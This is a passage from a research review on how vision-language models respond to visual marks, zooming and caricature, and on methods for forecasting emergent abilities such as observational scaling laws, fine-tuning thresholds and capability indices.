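Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FALIP*, studied how a circle changes the attention inside CLIP's image encoder. They worked mainly with ViT-B/16, one of the weaker encoders in the table. Its attention shifted towards the marked region too, so a small encoder reacts to the circle even though it makes poor use of it. Some attention heads responded much more strongly than others.

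A circle also damages the picture a little. It covers some detail and adds red where there was none, and in these tests it slightly lowered CLIP's accuracy at telling dog breeds and bird species apart. Blurring everything outside the region, another common kind of emphasis, lowered it more. Zhuang and colleagues therefore left the picture alone and changed the attention directly:

$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$

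The fraction is the usual attention score between parts of the image, and *V* holds the content that attention mixes. The added term *M* raises the scores of the squares in the chosen region, most at the centre and less towards the edge, and is zero elsewhere. It applies only to the token that summarises the whole image.

This improved accuracy on all four classification datasets. On one set of object descriptions, the small encoder found the right object 45.4% of the time, versus 39.7% with a red circle. The small model evidently had more visual information than it used with the circle, and larger encoders may do better partly because they are better at directing attention to that information.

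### Circled people and criminal labels

News reports often circle suspects and missing people, and CLIP seems to have learned that association. Shtedritski and colleagues gave it 1,000 synthetic faces and 1,352 photographs of people, with and without circles, and had it choose among positive captions ("honest person"), neutral ones ("person") and criminal ones (such as "thief").

The best CLIP model chose a criminal caption for 63.9% of the plain faces and 80.9% of the circled ones. For the photographs, the share rose from 29.8% to 47.9%. The other three transformer encoders showed the same effect, with rises of 10 to 32 points. The exception was RN50x16, whose share fell by 5 points on faces and rose by only 4 on photographs. CLIP had to pick one of the captions, and a model that chooses a criminal caption for most plain faces is unreliable even without circles. The change is still troubling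 because the person in the picture is the same.

Even ViT-B/32, the smallest encoder, chose criminal captions 15 points more often for circled faces and 24 points more often for circled photographs, although it was poor at using a circle to find a beak. The unwanted association therefore appeared at a smaller scale than the useful skill, and a forecaster who tracked only the skill would have expected the association too late.

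### Marks in models that answer in words

CLIP learned about marks by accident, but some developers deliberately trained later VLMs to understand them. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023), for example, was built to understand whatever marks a user draws. The paper also introduced ViP-Bench, a test of 303 image-question pairs about marked regions that covers recognition, reading, maths and other skills. GPT-4V, then a leading VLM, mislocated an object in one of the examples.

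Most VLMs of 2026 also do better when someone marks the picture in a way that suits the question. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, on the same scenes drawn with and without numbers, light grey shading inside the shapes, or faint grid lines. These marks apply equally to every item, so they are less selective than a circle, but they show whether a model uses what someone has added to a picture.

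When models had to count shapes of one kind, numbering every shape raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average. Shading raised it by only 1.7 points and grid lines lowered it by 4.1, so extra marks don't help in themselves. On plain pictures, 84.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers referred to shapes vaguely, with phrases such as "the upper-left one", and the model could lose track and count a shape twice. When the shapes were numbered, 86% of its answers used the numbers. Similarly, on a clock-reading task, average accuracy rose from 23.9% with no numerals on the dials to 31.8% with four and 38.0% with all twelve.

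Chen and colleagues also ran the counting task on six sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, but numbering added between 9.0 and 23.5 points at every size, and the gain did not shrink steadily as the models grew. A language model can write down a printed number and refer back to it, which probably makes numbers easier to use than circles. If so, numbers are one of the few kinds of visual mark for which there is a decent basis for forecasting from text, provided the model can read them.

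Two further studies suggest that the mark can matter more than the choice of model. *Cross-modal Context-aware Learning for Visual Prompt Guided Multimodal Image Understanding* (2025) describes a model for aerial and satellite images that captions and outlines whatever the user has boxed. Removing the box made its results much worse, while changing the size of its language model mattered far less. The model was trained to expect a box, so removing it was bound to hurt. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) compared two VLMs and found that adding curated notes to the input helped both. But making a model describe the image before reasoning could hurt the weaker one, because it then reasoned from its own mistakes.

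### Drawing on a picture to explain an answer

*SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether models can add marks to an image. It builds on the stroke language of SketchAgent, which produced the sketches in the previous section, but the model draws on an existing image instead of a blank canvas. The prompt describes how to write lines, arrows, boxes and labels as coordinates. A program then draws them in a separate layer over the image, so the original stays intact. The team did not train the models.

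They compared each model's accuracy when it only answered and when it also drew. Scores are percentages, and the last row is a detection score, not a share of correct answers.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro, answer only | Gemini 3 Pro, with drawing | GPT-5, answer only | GPT-5, with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting where a dropped ball lands | 89.3 | 96.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| The same, in computer-made scenes | 83.8 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
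| Checking a path through a maze | 99.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Counting objects | 93.0 | 94.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Labelling the parts of an object | 64.1 | 60.3 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 63.1 | 58.8 | 22.4 | 18.7 |

Drawing raised accuracy a little on some tasks and lowered it on others. The paper's headline gain of up to 28.5 points is over other drawing systems, not over the same model answering in words. The main benefit is that a person can use the drawing to check the answer, but GPT-5's drawings were much less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini placed 95.9% of its counting marks on the right objects. GPT-5 counted correctly 75.4% of the time but placed only 51.0% of its marks correctly, so its drawing was often wrong when its number was right. In connecting numbered dots, Gemini's typical error was 4.6 pixels and GPT-5's was 40.1.

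The systems trained specifically to draw on images did much worse. ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL, judged 62.5% of maze paths correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its training had included a similar task. On the computer-generated ball scenes it scored 30.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. ViLaSR, trained from a 7-billion-parameter VLM, was no better. General ability mattered more here than practice at the particular skill, but the trained systems were much smaller, so this is not a fair test of whether the training helped.

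Size seems to matter for following the drawing instructions, too. SketchVLM worked on open models from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 up to Kimi K3, which came close to Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not work on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL is also older than the others, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of better training. The developers of the stronger models may also have trained them to give coordinates, so SketchVLM is "training-free" only in the sense that Collins and colleagues did no further training.

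In most of these tasks, the instructions specify what to mark. Choosing the mark is closer to real emphasis, and the study of numbering and grids includes a small test of this. Chen and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.5 written rules for when to use each kind of mark, example images, and a script for drawing the marks on a copy of a map. The agent added marks for 57 of 100 questions about maps. Its average score rose from about 76% to 80%, with nearly all of the gain on questions that involve counting, listing or following a route. The agent picked sensible marks, but it was following rules about which mark suits which kind of question.

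### Cropping and zooming

A model can add emphasis for its own use by zooming, which means cropping part of the image, enlarging it and processing it again. Models need this because they shrink large photographs to fit their input limits. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts at most 3.8 megapixels, so a detail 50 pixels wide in a 45-megapixel photograph shrinks to about 15 pixels.

Unlike CLIP's response to the red circle, this ability came mostly from direct training. OpenAI's o3 made zooming popular, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), and many teams have since taught it to open models by reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at each question and adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) explains that a model may avoid the tool at first, because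 clumsy zooming earns a lower reward, and adds a separate reward for zooming well. *CodeV* (2025) instead starts with supervised examples of good crops, so that reinforcement learning refines that habit "rather than discovering cropping behavior from scratch".

It is also unclear how much the zooming itself contributes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two VLMs at 21 checkpoints during training, each time with and without the zoom tool. They split the improvement in two:

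$f_{\text{with}} = f_{\text{without}} + \Delta_{\text{tool}}$

The left side is the gain in accuracy since the start of training when the model can zoom. The first term on the right is the gain when it can't, and the second is the change in the tool's effect. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% without the tool and from 56% to 71% with it. Of the 15 points gained with the tool, the model would have gained ten without it. The other five come from the change in the tool's effect, since it lowered accuracy by four points at the start of training and now raises it by one.

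Ma and colleagues found this pattern in both models, one of which had trained with a zoom tool before its release. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. The rest came mainly from the tool doing less harm, such as causing fewer errors on questions the model could already answer. Training did little to help the models correct their mistakes by zooming. A high score from a model with a zoom tool is therefore weak evidence that it zooms well.

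In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a model can zoom in on an object and still misidentify it. They edited a photograph of a woman holding up a small device into three versions, in which the device is a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Without zooming, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna answered "smartphone" every time. DeepEyes, an earlier zooming agent, enlarged the whole remote and then wrote that the close-up confirmed a smartphone. When the team gave it only that close-up in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote", so it could recognise the object but had first answered with what people usually hold up.

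Ordinary training can't correct this, because on a single photograph a lucky guess earns the same reward as looking. Lin and colleagues therefore train on the versions together. The credit for an attempt is

$A = (1 + \lambda w)(c - \bar{c})$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the other attempts on the same version. The weight *w* is the product of the model's success rates on the other versions, and λ sets how much it counts. A model that always answers "smartphone" gets *c* equal to $\bar{c}$ on every version, so it earns no credit. The largest credit goes to a right answer on one version when the model already gets the others right.

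The team tested it on 762 sets of photographs, most with three versions each, in which the object typically covers less than 0.01% of the picture. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right, so one that ignores the object has at most a 1 in 27 chance of passing a set of three. The new method passed 63.3% of the sets, against 59.3% for the standard method trained on the same data. This modest gain disappeared when the team took *w* from unrelated photographs, so it comes from the comparison between versions. The new model zoomed in on the object no more often than one trained without *w*, but it read the object correctly more often.

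### Exaggerating a face

Caricature emphasises by distortion instead of by marking. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014) gives a geometric definition. Treat each face as a point in a space of faces, with the average face at *m*. The caricature of a face *f* lies further out on the line from *m* through *f*:

$\text{caricature} = m + k\,(f - m), \quad k > 1$

If the average nose is 50 millimetres long and someone's is 56, then *k* = 2 doubles the difference and gives a nose of 62. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) explains that a face becomes more distinctive the further it moves from the average along this line. Nobody has to choose what to emphasize, because the rule exaggerates whatever is already unusual. But it requires a good estimate of the average face, which a model is more likely to get from pictures than from text.

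Machines long had trouble with such drawings. The 2014 survey reports that the best early system identified the right person on the first guess 22.7% of the time, and it needed facial traits that people had labelled by hand. Later work had more data, such as *WebCaricature* (2017), which contains 12,016 images of 252 people.

Generating a caricature is hard because likeness and exaggeration conflict. In *CaricHarmony*, Wang, Chen and Song (2026) give an image generator a photograph of a person and a sketch with exaggerated features, and find that it tends to produce either an ordinary portrait or an unrecognisable distortion. To fix this, they run the generator three times in parallel, once with only the photograph, once with only the sketch, and once with both. At intervals during generation, they steer the third run towards whichever of the other two it has drifted from. The method takes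 16 seconds per picture and needs no extra training.

Sixteen volunteers rated pictures from 1 to 10 and gave the method 7.81 overall, against 6.06 for the best earlier one. It scored 8.08 for following the sketch (against 5.51) and 6.83 for likeness (against 6.73 for the closest rival). CLIP's similarity score ranked likeness slightly differently, with two earlier methods ahead. Wang and colleagues trust the volunteers more, since CLIP measures distorted faces poorly. The underlying generator learned to draw faces in its general training, but the person who drew the sketch chose what to exaggerate. In the automatic tests, the sketches were the outlines of caricatures by human artists.

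ChatGPT chooses what to emphasise when it draws a caricature. In February 2026, many people asked it for a caricature of themselves and their job, and Business Standard's *ChatGPT caricature trend 2026* (2026) describes the results as recognisable, with somewhat exaggerated features. Much of the emphasis was on props. According to Mint's *ChatGPT viral caricature trend*, the pictures were full of items such as screens of code, books with oddly specific titles and coffee mugs, which the model chose partly from the user's earlier conversations. Language training plausibly teaches a model to choose a telling detail about someone from text.

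ChatGPT also makes mistakes that have little to do with drawing. Mukesh (2026) collected examples in *5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong*, including an education director who appeared with a chainsaw and a male fitness personality who appeared as a woman with a child. These are a few social media complaints, and nobody has published a success or failure rate. The trend shows that the model can draw caricatures, but the origin of this ability is unclear because OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained the model on them.

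## Can the methods for forecasting emergence be used for visual abilities?

The methods for forecasting emergence can only partly be used for visual abilities. Two methods have worked on language-only models. One predicts a model's score on a task from its scores on other tests, and a version of it already predicts the average scores of VLMs well. The other trains small models directly on the task and uses the results to estimate how far a model must scale before it can do the task without that training. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this second kind for a visual ability. Both methods need a task that already has a test, so neither would have predicted that CLIP would respond to red circles.

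### Predicting one score from many others

An ordinary scaling law needs one family of models trained in the same way at many sizes, and most families come in only three to five. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by pooling 77 public models from 21 families. Its method predicts the stronger models' scores on a task from the weaker models' scores on that task and all the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

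They began with scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that preserve most of the variation between models. Three such sums preserved about 97% of the variation. One, roughly an average of all the tests, preserved nearly 80% alone, and the other two gave most weight to reasoning and to programming. Three numbers, together written $S_m$, then replace the long list of scores for each model *m*.

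Next, they fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' accuracy on the target task:

$\text{accuracy}_m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)}}$

Here β sets how much each of the three numbers counts for this task, and α shifts the curve left or right. An S-curve suits accuracy because accuracy must stay between 0 and 100%. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen found in 2024 that this shape also works best when the input is a model's scale. To predict a stronger model's accuracy, one puts its three numbers into the formula.

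Pooling model families works because, within a family, the general capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so benchmark scores are a better common scale than compute.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and tested them on 30 that had used more. Four of the target tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on compute. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still held, which is stronger evidence than any test on models that existed when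 the team chose its method.

However, the "weaker" models were trained with less compute and did not necessarily lack the ability. On the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the small models were already near perfect that the team cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value to make the test harder. The method generally needs a few models that have started to improve, even if they score only slightly above chance. If every model scores at chance, an S-curve that rises next year fits the data as well as one that rises in ten years.

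The result most relevant to vision is about agents, which act over many steps instead of answering a question. The curves predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks from ordinary benchmarks and the agent scores of weaker models. Programming scores contributed heavily to these predictions. So existing tests can sometimes predict performance on a new kind of task, provided that they measure the abilities it requires.

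The method also needs few models, since twelve well-chosen ones gave nearly the same curves as all 47. The model families can differ in training as long as the standard scores reflect those differences. This condition is hard to meet for visual abilities, because two VLMs with identical text scores may have different image encoders and very different image data.

### Text scores and the average VLM

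Li and colleagues built their formula for VLM accuracy in a similar way. They cut and merged their text benchmarks to 40, reduced those to three components, and combined these into the score *S*. They then fitted the formula to VLMs whose language models had up to 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the accuracy of VLMs built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At the first checkpoint, the prediction was off by 1.9 points for the base model and 0.7 points for the version trained to follow instructions. When they fitted the formula without one whole model family, most predictions for that family were still close. Extrapolations from parameter count or a plain average of the text scores were less accurate.

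This is the best evidence that one can forecast a VLM's performance from its language model. However, the formula is linear in *S*, so it fits an average of many benchmarks reasonably well but fits poorly when a single ability stays at chance and then improves sharply. Training the VLMs also took 25,000 GPU-days.

The formula's weights for the text benchmarks are also odd. The largest positive weight went to closing sequences of brackets correctly. Two of the 40 benchmarks resemble visual tasks because the model has to recognise shapes drawn with text characters. The one with words got a small positive weight, and the one with handwritten digits got a small negative weight. The weights are unreliable because the benchmarks overlap so much, so the negative weight doesn't mean that skill with drawn digits harms vision. Still, the formula evidently doesn't succeed by favouring the text benchmarks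 that most resemble visual tasks.

Forecasting visual scores from text benchmarks may succeed partly because many "visual" benchmarks depend largely on text ability. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an image encoder to several language models and trained only the small connector between them. They tested the models on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures that is one of the 35 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' average. The largest model, GLM-5.2 (743 billion parameters), scored 71.4% with the pictures and 63.6% without them, so a forecast of its score from text benchmarks is mostly a forecast of text ability.

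BLINK's single-image tasks are different, because GLM-5.2 did no better than chance on them without the pictures. GLM-5.2 and another very large model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, tied on a harder version of MMMU (56.8% and 56.9%), but scored 50.9% and 56.6% on these BLINK tasks. An average would hide this kind of difference. The difference is uncertain, however, because each score has a margin of error of about three points and Nemotron often failed to give a readable answer.

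The same experiment shows why text ability is a better input than size. With Qwen3 language models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, scores on the harder MMMU were 31.9%, 41.3%, 45.3% and 43.4%. Anyone extending that line would have predicted a ceiling at around 45%, and the two very large models beat it by about 12 points. (They also had somewhat different connector training, so size isn't the only thing that changed.)

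### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with the harder case, in which every available model is still at chance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that fails when it gets only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, and the more examples it trains on, the weaker it can be to begin with. The method follows that relationship back towards zero examples:

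1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all fail at the task when prompted, and record the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint several times, each time on a different number of examples *D*, from a few hundred up to the full training set.
3. For each *D*, find the loss *E* at which scores start to rise from the floor.
4. Fit a curve through these thresholds, $E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where *k*, α and *C* are constants.
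5. Set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The curve now gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without any fine-tuning.

A scaling law then converts that loss into parameters or compute. (In practice the team fitted steps 3 and 4 together, and calculated a range of plausible thresholds as well as a best guess.)

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* tests its forecasting method on four text tasks: MMLU, maths word problems, common-sense questions, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, it predicts the thresholds of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tasks. Excluding the best checkpoints showed how early the method would have worked. It needed 4.3 times less compute than the ability itself requires for MMLU, 3.9 times less for maths, 2.3 times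 less for grammar and 1.9 times less for common sense. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but small models already had some of that skill.

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss allows a large error in model size, because loss falls so slowly as models grow. In one case study, the team estimated when Llama 2 would start to solve the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even its 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16%. They predicted this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters under Llama 2's scaling law, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss changes the estimated size by a factor of two or three. Nobody can check the forecast, because it applies only to a larger model trained on the same data.

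Unlike observational scaling, this method doesn't need a model that can already do the task when prompted. It does need a task that a model can learn from examples, a training set for that task, and checkpoints whose losses are comparable. To compare two versions of a model family trained on different text, Snell and colleagues had to measure the loss of both on a third collection. The method then correctly predicted which version would learn MMLU first. The team expects it to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and doesn't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold.

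The range of plausible thresholds is probably too narrow, because the small checkpoints all came from a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that the point at which an ability emerges varies from run to run.

### The nearest thing to this with images

All of Snell and colleagues' tasks involve text or code. In the closest experiment with images, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the connector on 1,000 examples of one visual skill at a time. They used GLM-5.2 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and kept the language model and the image encoder frozen. The table gives scores on the matching BLINK tasks.

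| Skill | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a point between two photographs | 26.2% | 56.4% | 26.2% | 53.5% |
| Judging which pictures look alike | 57.8% | 84.4% | 59.3% | 79.3% |
| Matching points with the same meaning, such as two animals' ears | 23.7% | 40.3% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% | 40.8% | 37.5% |

On matching by meaning, the two models looked equally poor before training, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples separated them. Snell and colleagues use this effect to tell which of two failing models is closer to succeeding. The same model also scored higher on a separate set of test questions after training (45.6% against 34.8%). But each skill had only one training run, each BLINK task has fewer than about 150 questions, and two language models are too few to fit a curve.

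These scores also show how a forecast from scale can go wrong. Before the extra training, Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored only 1.8 points higher on BLINK's multi-image tasks with the pictures than without them, and concluded that comparing images "does not emerge from single-image training". A forecaster plotting that ability against the size of the language model would have drawn a flat line and predicted failure for years. Yet training on a thousand examples raised the score on one such skill from about 26% to 56%, although the team merged each question's pictures into one for this test, which may have made it easier. The model had lacked a small amount of the right data, which no text benchmark measures.

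It also isn't clear what to put on the horizontal axis for a VLM. Snell and colleagues measure scale by a model's loss on text, but if the language model is frozen, that loss stays the same even as the model gains the ability to use images. Loss on the image training data isn't much better. In all four Qwen3 models, it stayed flat and then fell sharply. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. In BAGEL, Deng and colleagues found no sign of new abilities in the loss curves. For contrastive models, the loss depends on how many captions each image competes with, so losses from models trained with different batch sizes aren't comparable. ImageNet accuracy might work instead, since it tracks when CLIP models begin to read.

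### One general score and what it leaves out

How far a text score can stand in for a visual one depends on whether models have something like general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that they do, at least as an approximation. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the index borrows a technique from educational testing, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, on one scale:

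$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$

The slope *a* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach, also extrapolates the resulting trend over time to make simple forecasts.

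Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores from the 39 benchmarks behind the index. The largest component explains about half the variation and has similar positive weights on all the benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. The share is lower than the 80% in Ruan and colleagues' data, probably because their models ranged from very weak to strong, which makes scores on any two tests more correlated.

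The next component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It has positive weights on agentic tests, such as doing office work at a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). Its weights are negative on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos (−0.35), on VPCT, which involves predicting where a ball in a drawing will land (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The component is named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The label "bad at vision" is slightly too simple, since models usually operate a computer by looking at screenshots, but the pattern fits Claude Opus 4.5's low score on BabyVision.

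Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general component. There may be one deep ability that improves everything when raised, or there may be separate abilities that developers work on all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The distinction matters for inferring visual scores from text scores. If there is one deep ability, the inference should hold even for visual tasks that nobody has trained for. If the abilities are separate, it holds only for visual tasks that developers care about.

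Epoch AI later reported a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (One paragraph on the page swaps the last two numbers, but the order here is the one that makes sense.) At 0.68, one benchmark accounts for a little under half the variation in models' ranking on another. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures don't compare text with vision. Li and colleagues do compare them and find a rank correlation of 0.79 across 17 VLMs, but their comparison has the familiar weakness of counting MMMU and similar tests as vision.

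All these correlations are partly due to models improving over time. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and a benchmark that covers only recent models will correlate less with the others. The high correlations are therefore better evidence for predicting which of two generations has better visual abilities than for comparing two rivals released in the same month.

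In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four axes instead of one and added human test-takers. They did this because a single axis can't represent both a test like VPCT, which people find trivial and models find hard, and a graduate science exam, which people often find harder than models do. The four axes corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering benchmarks. They predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

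None of the four axes is vision. VPCT fell on the puzzle axis, next to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. This may mean that VPCT depends more on reasoning than on vision, or just that the data contain too few visual tests to form a separate axis. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the researchers had to add assumptions (for example, that each new model in a line probably improves on the last) before repeated runs agreed on the same axes. Even then, the runs disagreed about where to place the human groups. On the puzzle axis, six of ten runs put the best models of that summer above the average person, and four put them below. Every run used the same data, so a forecast of when models will match people on that axis would also vary from run to run.

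### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is made up. Suppose a new test asks models to read diagrams on which someone has circled or crossed out parts. It has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, and guessing earns nothing. A model has a general capability of 150. Its expected score is

$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1 \times (150 - 160)}} = 27\%$

This developer's models need a capability of 160 to reach 50%. If they gain one point a month, they will reach it in ten months.

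The model then scores 12% on the test. Solving the formula for *C* gives 140, so on this test the model performs like one ten points weaker. It now needs to gain 20 points, and the date it does so depends on whether and how the visual shortfall changes.

| Assumption | Visual level now | Points to go | Months until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision matches the general score | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Vision is behind and improves at the same rate | 140 | 20 | 20 |
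| Vision is behind and improves at two thirds of the rate | 140 | 20 | 30 |
| Vision is behind, but the developer trains for it and it improves twice as fast | 140 | 20 | 10 |

One measurement doubled the forecast, and text scores don't help choose between the last three rows. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because a score of 12% on a 100-question test is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 20%. That alone widens the 20-month forecast to a range of 14 to 26 months.

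Epoch AI publishes domain scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same principle, so a model may have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. A model gets a domain score only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain, because scores at the floor or ceiling contain almost no information. A visual score under the same rule would leave out the abilities that have not yet emerged.

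### What it would take for sketches and circles

The red-circle test on birds is well suited to observational scaling. It has a clear score, and even the smallest CLIP model did better than chance, so weak models' scores can be used to fit the curve. Researchers could take the hundred or so public CLIP models, reduce their ordinary scores on classification and retrieval to a few components, and fit the S-curve on the weaker half, without training any models. Fine-tuning would work too, because a program can draw circles on any number of photographs. But both forecasts would use only image scores, because CLIP has no language-only predecessor to forecast from.

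Drawing simplified pictures in code is a better test of forecasting from language, because language-only models can do it. One could collect text benchmark scores for a dozen models, ask each for sketches of 50 kinds of object, have CLIP or people try to recognise them, and check whether programming scores matter as much for predicting the results as they do for agents. Vinker and colleagues' four models are a start, but all four already had some skill. Direct training on such drawings would make forecasting harder, because it moves a model off the curve, as in the last row of the table above, without showing in its text scores.

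Neither method can yet forecast the ability to choose what to leave out of a sketch, because nobody has given VLMs the drawing game that Fan and colleagues gave to people.

### Predicting when and predicting which

Each of these methods requires someone to specify the task in advance. Ruan and colleagues took theirs from a list of abilities that had already surprised people. Snell and colleagues need a training set, which people build only for abilities they have already thought of. The methods can predict when a specified ability will appear, sometimes accurately, but they can't identify which abilities to forecast.

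Some research can forecast, within limits, which things a model will learn. Berti and colleagues describe a framework that uses the make-up of the training data to predict which individual pieces of knowledge a model of a given size will acquire. Udandarao and colleagues do something similar for images, using the number of captioned pictures of a thing to predict how well CLIP recognises it. Both methods work because researchers can go through the data beforehand to list facts or objects and then rank them. Skills and habits are harder to list this way.

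Shtedritski and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for marked pictures because they had already seen CLIP respond to a circle drawn on an image. Even a perfect forecast of that skill would have given no reason to check whether a circle also made CLIP more likely to call a person a criminal.

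## How well did people foresee what multimodal models would do?

When people extrapolated measured trends, their predictions for text benchmarks were fairly close, though usually too low. They were much worse at predicting which inputs a new model would accept or which visual abilities it would gain. The best-documented visual forecast is a bet about whether image generators would learn to put the right objects in the right places. The optimist won, but the problem took about three years to solve, and he had first expected it to take months.

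### A forecast of GPT-4 from scaling laws

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, a writer on the forum LessWrong tried to predict its performance from public information. The method in *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023) has four steps:

1. Estimate the training compute from the number of GPUs OpenAI might have and the length of the training run. The median estimate was 18 times GPT-3's compute.
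2. Choose a model size and a number of training tokens that suit this compute (175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens).
3. Put both numbers into a scaling law, which gives a loss of 1.87. The same formula gives 2.00 for GPT-3.
4. Fit a straight line to the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models, and read off the score at 1.87.

The author compared the forecast with the outcome in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*.

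| Property | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text only | Text and images |
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | About 2.2 × 10²⁵, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a second version |
| MMLU score | 78.9% (79.4% in the retrospective) | 86.4% |

The retrospective calls the MMLU forecast fairly accurate because it was off by only 8.1% of the actual score. A commenter replied that the forecast implied an error rate of about 20%, while GPT-4's was 13.6%, so it predicted about 50% more errors than GPT-4 made. Comparing error rates is more informative when scores are near the top of the scale.

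The fitted line was also fragile. It gains about two points for every 0.01 drop in loss, yet two of the five models behind it, GPT-3 and Gopher, had losses only 0.009 apart and MMLU scores 16 points apart. Some luck went into landing within eight points. Nor could the author check the predicted loss independently, because OpenAI published no comparable figure. The retrospective infers a loss of 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same five models in reverse. (It also cites OpenAI's reported loss on its own code, 1.2 bits per word, but converts it to 1.73 nats, the unit of the other losses. The correct figure is 0.83.)

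The author describes "text-only" as the most obvious mistake. It came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had reportedly said at a meetup that GPT-4 would handle only text, and not from the scaling law. The retrospective calls the neglect of advances such as image input the method's biggest limitation. Even a forecaster who knew GPT-4 would accept images could not have used this method to predict what it would do with them, because step 4 needs earlier models' scores on an image test and the five models had none.

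### Abilities that arrive in a strange order

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought such detailed forecasts were close to gambling. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022, nostalgebraist accepted that more scale almost always helps but found few other reliable trends. Some tasks improve smoothly, some stay at zero and then rise sharply, and some never improve. Whether a model "has" an ability can depend on the choice of test or on irrelevant details of phrasing.

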